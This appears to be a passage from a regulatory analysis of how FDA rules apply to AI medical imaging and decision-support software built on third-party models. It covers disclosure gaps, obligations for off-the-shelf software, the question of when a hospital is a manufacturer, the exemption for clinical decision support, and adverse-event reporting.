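About half the test scans for each finding were positive, far more than an emergency department would see, so a larger share of the tool's flags would be false in practice than in the test. Suppose that ten of 1,000 patients scanned have appendicitis. At the reported sensitivity of 97.9% and specificity of 97.8%, the tool would flag nearly all ten, along with about 22 patients who don't have it, so about two-thirds of its flags would be false.

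The tool can also be wrong about any of 11 findings. If the errors were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the findings would receive at least one false flag. The real figure may be lower, since errors probably cluster on the same difficult scans, but the summary gives only separate rates for each finding. False flags matter less here than in a diagnostic tool because radiologists still read every scan and the tool never moves an unflagged scan down the list.

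*Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a survey by the consultancy Innolitics, found the same wording in the summary of a second Aidoc tool, which the FDA cleared in February 2026. Neither clearance shows how the FDA would treat a network that a company had simply downloaded. The FDA encourages companies to disclose foundation models in their public summaries and plans to explore ways of tagging such devices, according to its list of authorised devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. For now, a hospital can't use that list to find every product built on someone else's weights.

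### How much cleared devices disclose

Aidoc's summary is more detailed than most. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 AI devices the FDA had cleared up to 2023.

| Information | Share of summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Size of the training sample | 53.3% |
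| Demographic information | 95.5% |

Only three of the 691 summaries reported outcomes for patients. Lin and colleagues also found 489 reports of adverse events, involving 36 devices. Most described malfunctions, but 30 described injuries and one described a death. Companies had recalled 40 of the devices, some more than once, mainly because of software problems. An adverse event report does not establish that the device caused the harm, and a device may have few reports because nobody noticed its errors.

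As with CE-marked products, the confidential file may contain better evidence than what is public. Akshay Chaudhari, a Stanford researcher, told MedTech Dive that there is little public information to support companies' claims about foundation models, and that the clearance summaries are the best source available.

### What the FDA expects of the company that submits

To sell its outlining software in the United States as well, the company would need clearance from the FDA, which would expect it to account for the downloaded network under five sets of rules and recommendations.

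| Rule or guidance | What the company has to provide | Training data it did not collect |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on off-the-shelf software | The component's version, purpose, tests, known faults and maintenance plan | Not mentioned, though risky components call for a check of the developer's methods |
| January 2025 draft on AI-enabled functions | A description of the model, its data, its performance and its monitoring | The dataset behind any pre-trained model, and how the company obtained the model |
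| Quality rule, in force since 2 February 2026 | A working quality system, including control of suppliers | No specific requirement |
| List of software components | Every commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf component | No requirement |
| Change plan approved in advance | The planned changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks | Mainly concerns data for future retraining |

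The guidance on off-the-shelf software covers components whose life cycle the manufacturer does not fully control, much like SOUP in the international standard. Its older examples include operating systems. For most components, the company can rely on its own tests. But if a failure could seriously injure someone, the FDA also wants assurance that the original developer used proper development practices, normally through an audit. If an audit is impossible and the remaining risk is high, the component may be unsuitable.

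That could be a serious obstacle for software that outlines the spinal cord, because the Basel group has no duty to let a company audit it. The company could instead offer the published code, scans and labels, together with its own tests and the planner's check of every outline. The FDA's reviewers would decide whether this is enough, and a company should ask them before it submits.

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled functions comes closest to the data requirements in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act. Under the draft, the company should describe how its training and test data were collected and labelled, and how well they represent the intended patients. If it uses a pre-trained model, it should also identify the dataset used for pre-training. A company using TotalSegmentator could largely do this from the published material. If a network's publisher kept no records, the company could only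 report that the information is missing. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, but a company that departs from it should expect questions.

The new quality rule makes most of ISO 13485 part of American law, so a company that has built its European file around that standard can reuse much of its supplier assessment. The rule also removed an exception that let companies withhold supplier audit reports from inspectors, who can now ask to see even a critical report. The change is recent enough that the FDA's June 2026 letter to DEKA still cites sections of the old rule.

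The list of components, often called a software bill of materials, is required for devices that can connect to the internet. It is meant for cybersecurity, so it does not have to include whose scans trained the network. The company should record the checksum of the weights separately in case the list omits the weights.

Change plans let a company make specified updates without returning to the FDA for each one. A plan might allow the company to retrain the network on planning scans from partner hospitals, as long as every organ passes the agreed tests. A plan for adopting the Basel group's next weights would be harder to write, because the company can't describe in advance the data and methods that another party will choose. The company could still limit the plan to a defined kind of update and reject any release that doesn't fit.

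An earlier clearance does not replace this work. On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected a proposal to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k), as AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports. The agency reasoned that a company with one clearance may not be proficient in the processes used to develop that device, let alone future ones. This is particularly true of an integrator, because another organisation did part of the development.

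MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* describes an FDA paper which acknowledges that neither the device's developer nor the agency may know how a third party's large generative model works. Such a model can also receive more kinds of input than anyone could test. The paper discusses assessing the model's competence with benchmarks, somewhat as examiners assess doctors. Benchmarks would make the missing training records less of an obstacle, but only if the training data did not include the benchmark questions.

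### Whether a hospital is a manufacturer

American law has no direct counterpart to the MDR's exemption for in-house devices. If an American hospital builds outlining software on a downloaded network and uses it only on its own patients, the software's status depends on several older rules written for other products.

The case for treating the hospital as a manufacturer starts with the definition in the quality rule, which covers anyone who designs, makes, assembles or processes a finished device, whether or not they sell it. Under a policy from 2000, the FDA also applies manufacturers' duties to hospitals that clean a single-use device, such as a catheter, and prepare it for another patient. If reprocessing a catheter makes a hospital a manufacturer, building software to aim radiation should probably do so too.

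The hospital's best reply is to invoke an exemption for licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. These practitioners do not have to register with the FDA, and only those who have to register need 510(k) clearance. In one example from the FDA's policy on software, a doctor who writes an app and lets colleagues in the same group practice use it with their patients is not a manufacturer. The hospital could argue that its radiation oncologists are a larger group practice and that the engineer works on their behalf.

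A hospital could also argue that the clearance rules concern commercial distribution, whereas it uses its own software only in-house. A federal court in Texas gave hospitals some further encouragement in March 2025, when it struck down an FDA rule that treated tests that laboratories develop for their own use as devices. The court regarded such tests as professional services, and the FDA later withdrew the rule.

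Neither argument is secure. The exemption names practitioners, not institutions, and a hospital's IT department does not practise medicine. The Texas judgment concerned laboratory tests, which have their own federal law, and does not bind courts elsewhere. Congress has also excluded certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which it would not have needed to do if software could never be a device.

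Hospitals often argue more generally that they are practicing medicine. Federal law stops the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a *legally marketed* device for any condition. This protects a radiologist who uses the purchased lung-nodule tool for a purpose its vendor never intended, but gives much less protection to a hospital that builds a new device from an uncleared research network.

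The argument for the practitioner's exemption is therefore convincing when a doctor writes a small tool and shares it with close colleagues. It is much weaker when a hospital's engineers build and maintain software and install it in several departments. If the hospital gives the software to another hospital or starts a company to sell it, the exemption no longer fits.

### When decision support is not a device

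A hospital can avoid the question of who the manufacturer is if its software is not a device in the first place. Congress has excluded software that supports clinical decisions, provided that it meets four conditions:

- It does not process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as a guideline.
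- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The outlining network fails the first condition because it analyses CT scans. A planner's careful review of every outline does not change that.

A language model that reads written reports has a better chance. Suppose an American hospital copied Bonn's template for lung nodules, which takes a radiologist's report and recommends follow-up under a published guideline. The model processes text, and the radiologist can check its recommendation against the guideline. The hospital should have the software display the nodule's size, the risk factors it found and the row of the guideline it applied. An explanation the model generates afterwards would be weaker, because it may not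 match how the model reached its answer.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had been wary of software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The change helps with software that follows guidelines prescribing a single next step, but less with urgent sepsis alerts, because staff may have no time to review the reasons behind them.

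The best argument for this lighter approach is that hospitals can adapt decision support quickly to their own patients while a qualified professional remains in charge. The main argument against it is that busy professionals do not always check the recommendations. A radiologist who has accepted 200 sound recommendations may accept the next one without opening the guideline. The software would still meet the FDA's condition that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, so the hospital has to find out whether its staff are doing so.

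### How far the FDA has enforced the rules

The FDA does not appear to have taken public action against a hospital over AI software the hospital built only for its own patients. One reason is that hospitals do not normally register such software, so the agency has no list of it. The agency would usually inspect only if something else prompted it, such as a complaint or an injury.

Hospitals can reasonably infer that a carefully tested in-house tool is unlikely to attract the FDA's attention, but not that it is lawful, because the agency can change its priorities without changing the law. An injured patient's lawyer could also raise the tool's lack of clearance, even if the FDA had chosen not to act.

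The lack of enforcement has benefits. A hospital with a few hundred suitable patients a year could hardly justify the cost of a 510(k) submission, and with enforcement it might keep using a commercial product that performs worse on those patients. But without enforcement, nobody outside the hospital has to see the results of a local test before planners start using the network. A hospital that wants to rely on the exemption would be wise to keep a file it could show an inspector, with the intended purpose, the exact weights, the risk analysis and the results on its own scans.

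As users of devices, hospitals do have one clear duty, which is to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Within ten working days, they must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. A hospital that built the outlining software but denies being its manufacturer would have no other manufacturer to notify, so it should send its reports to the FDA.
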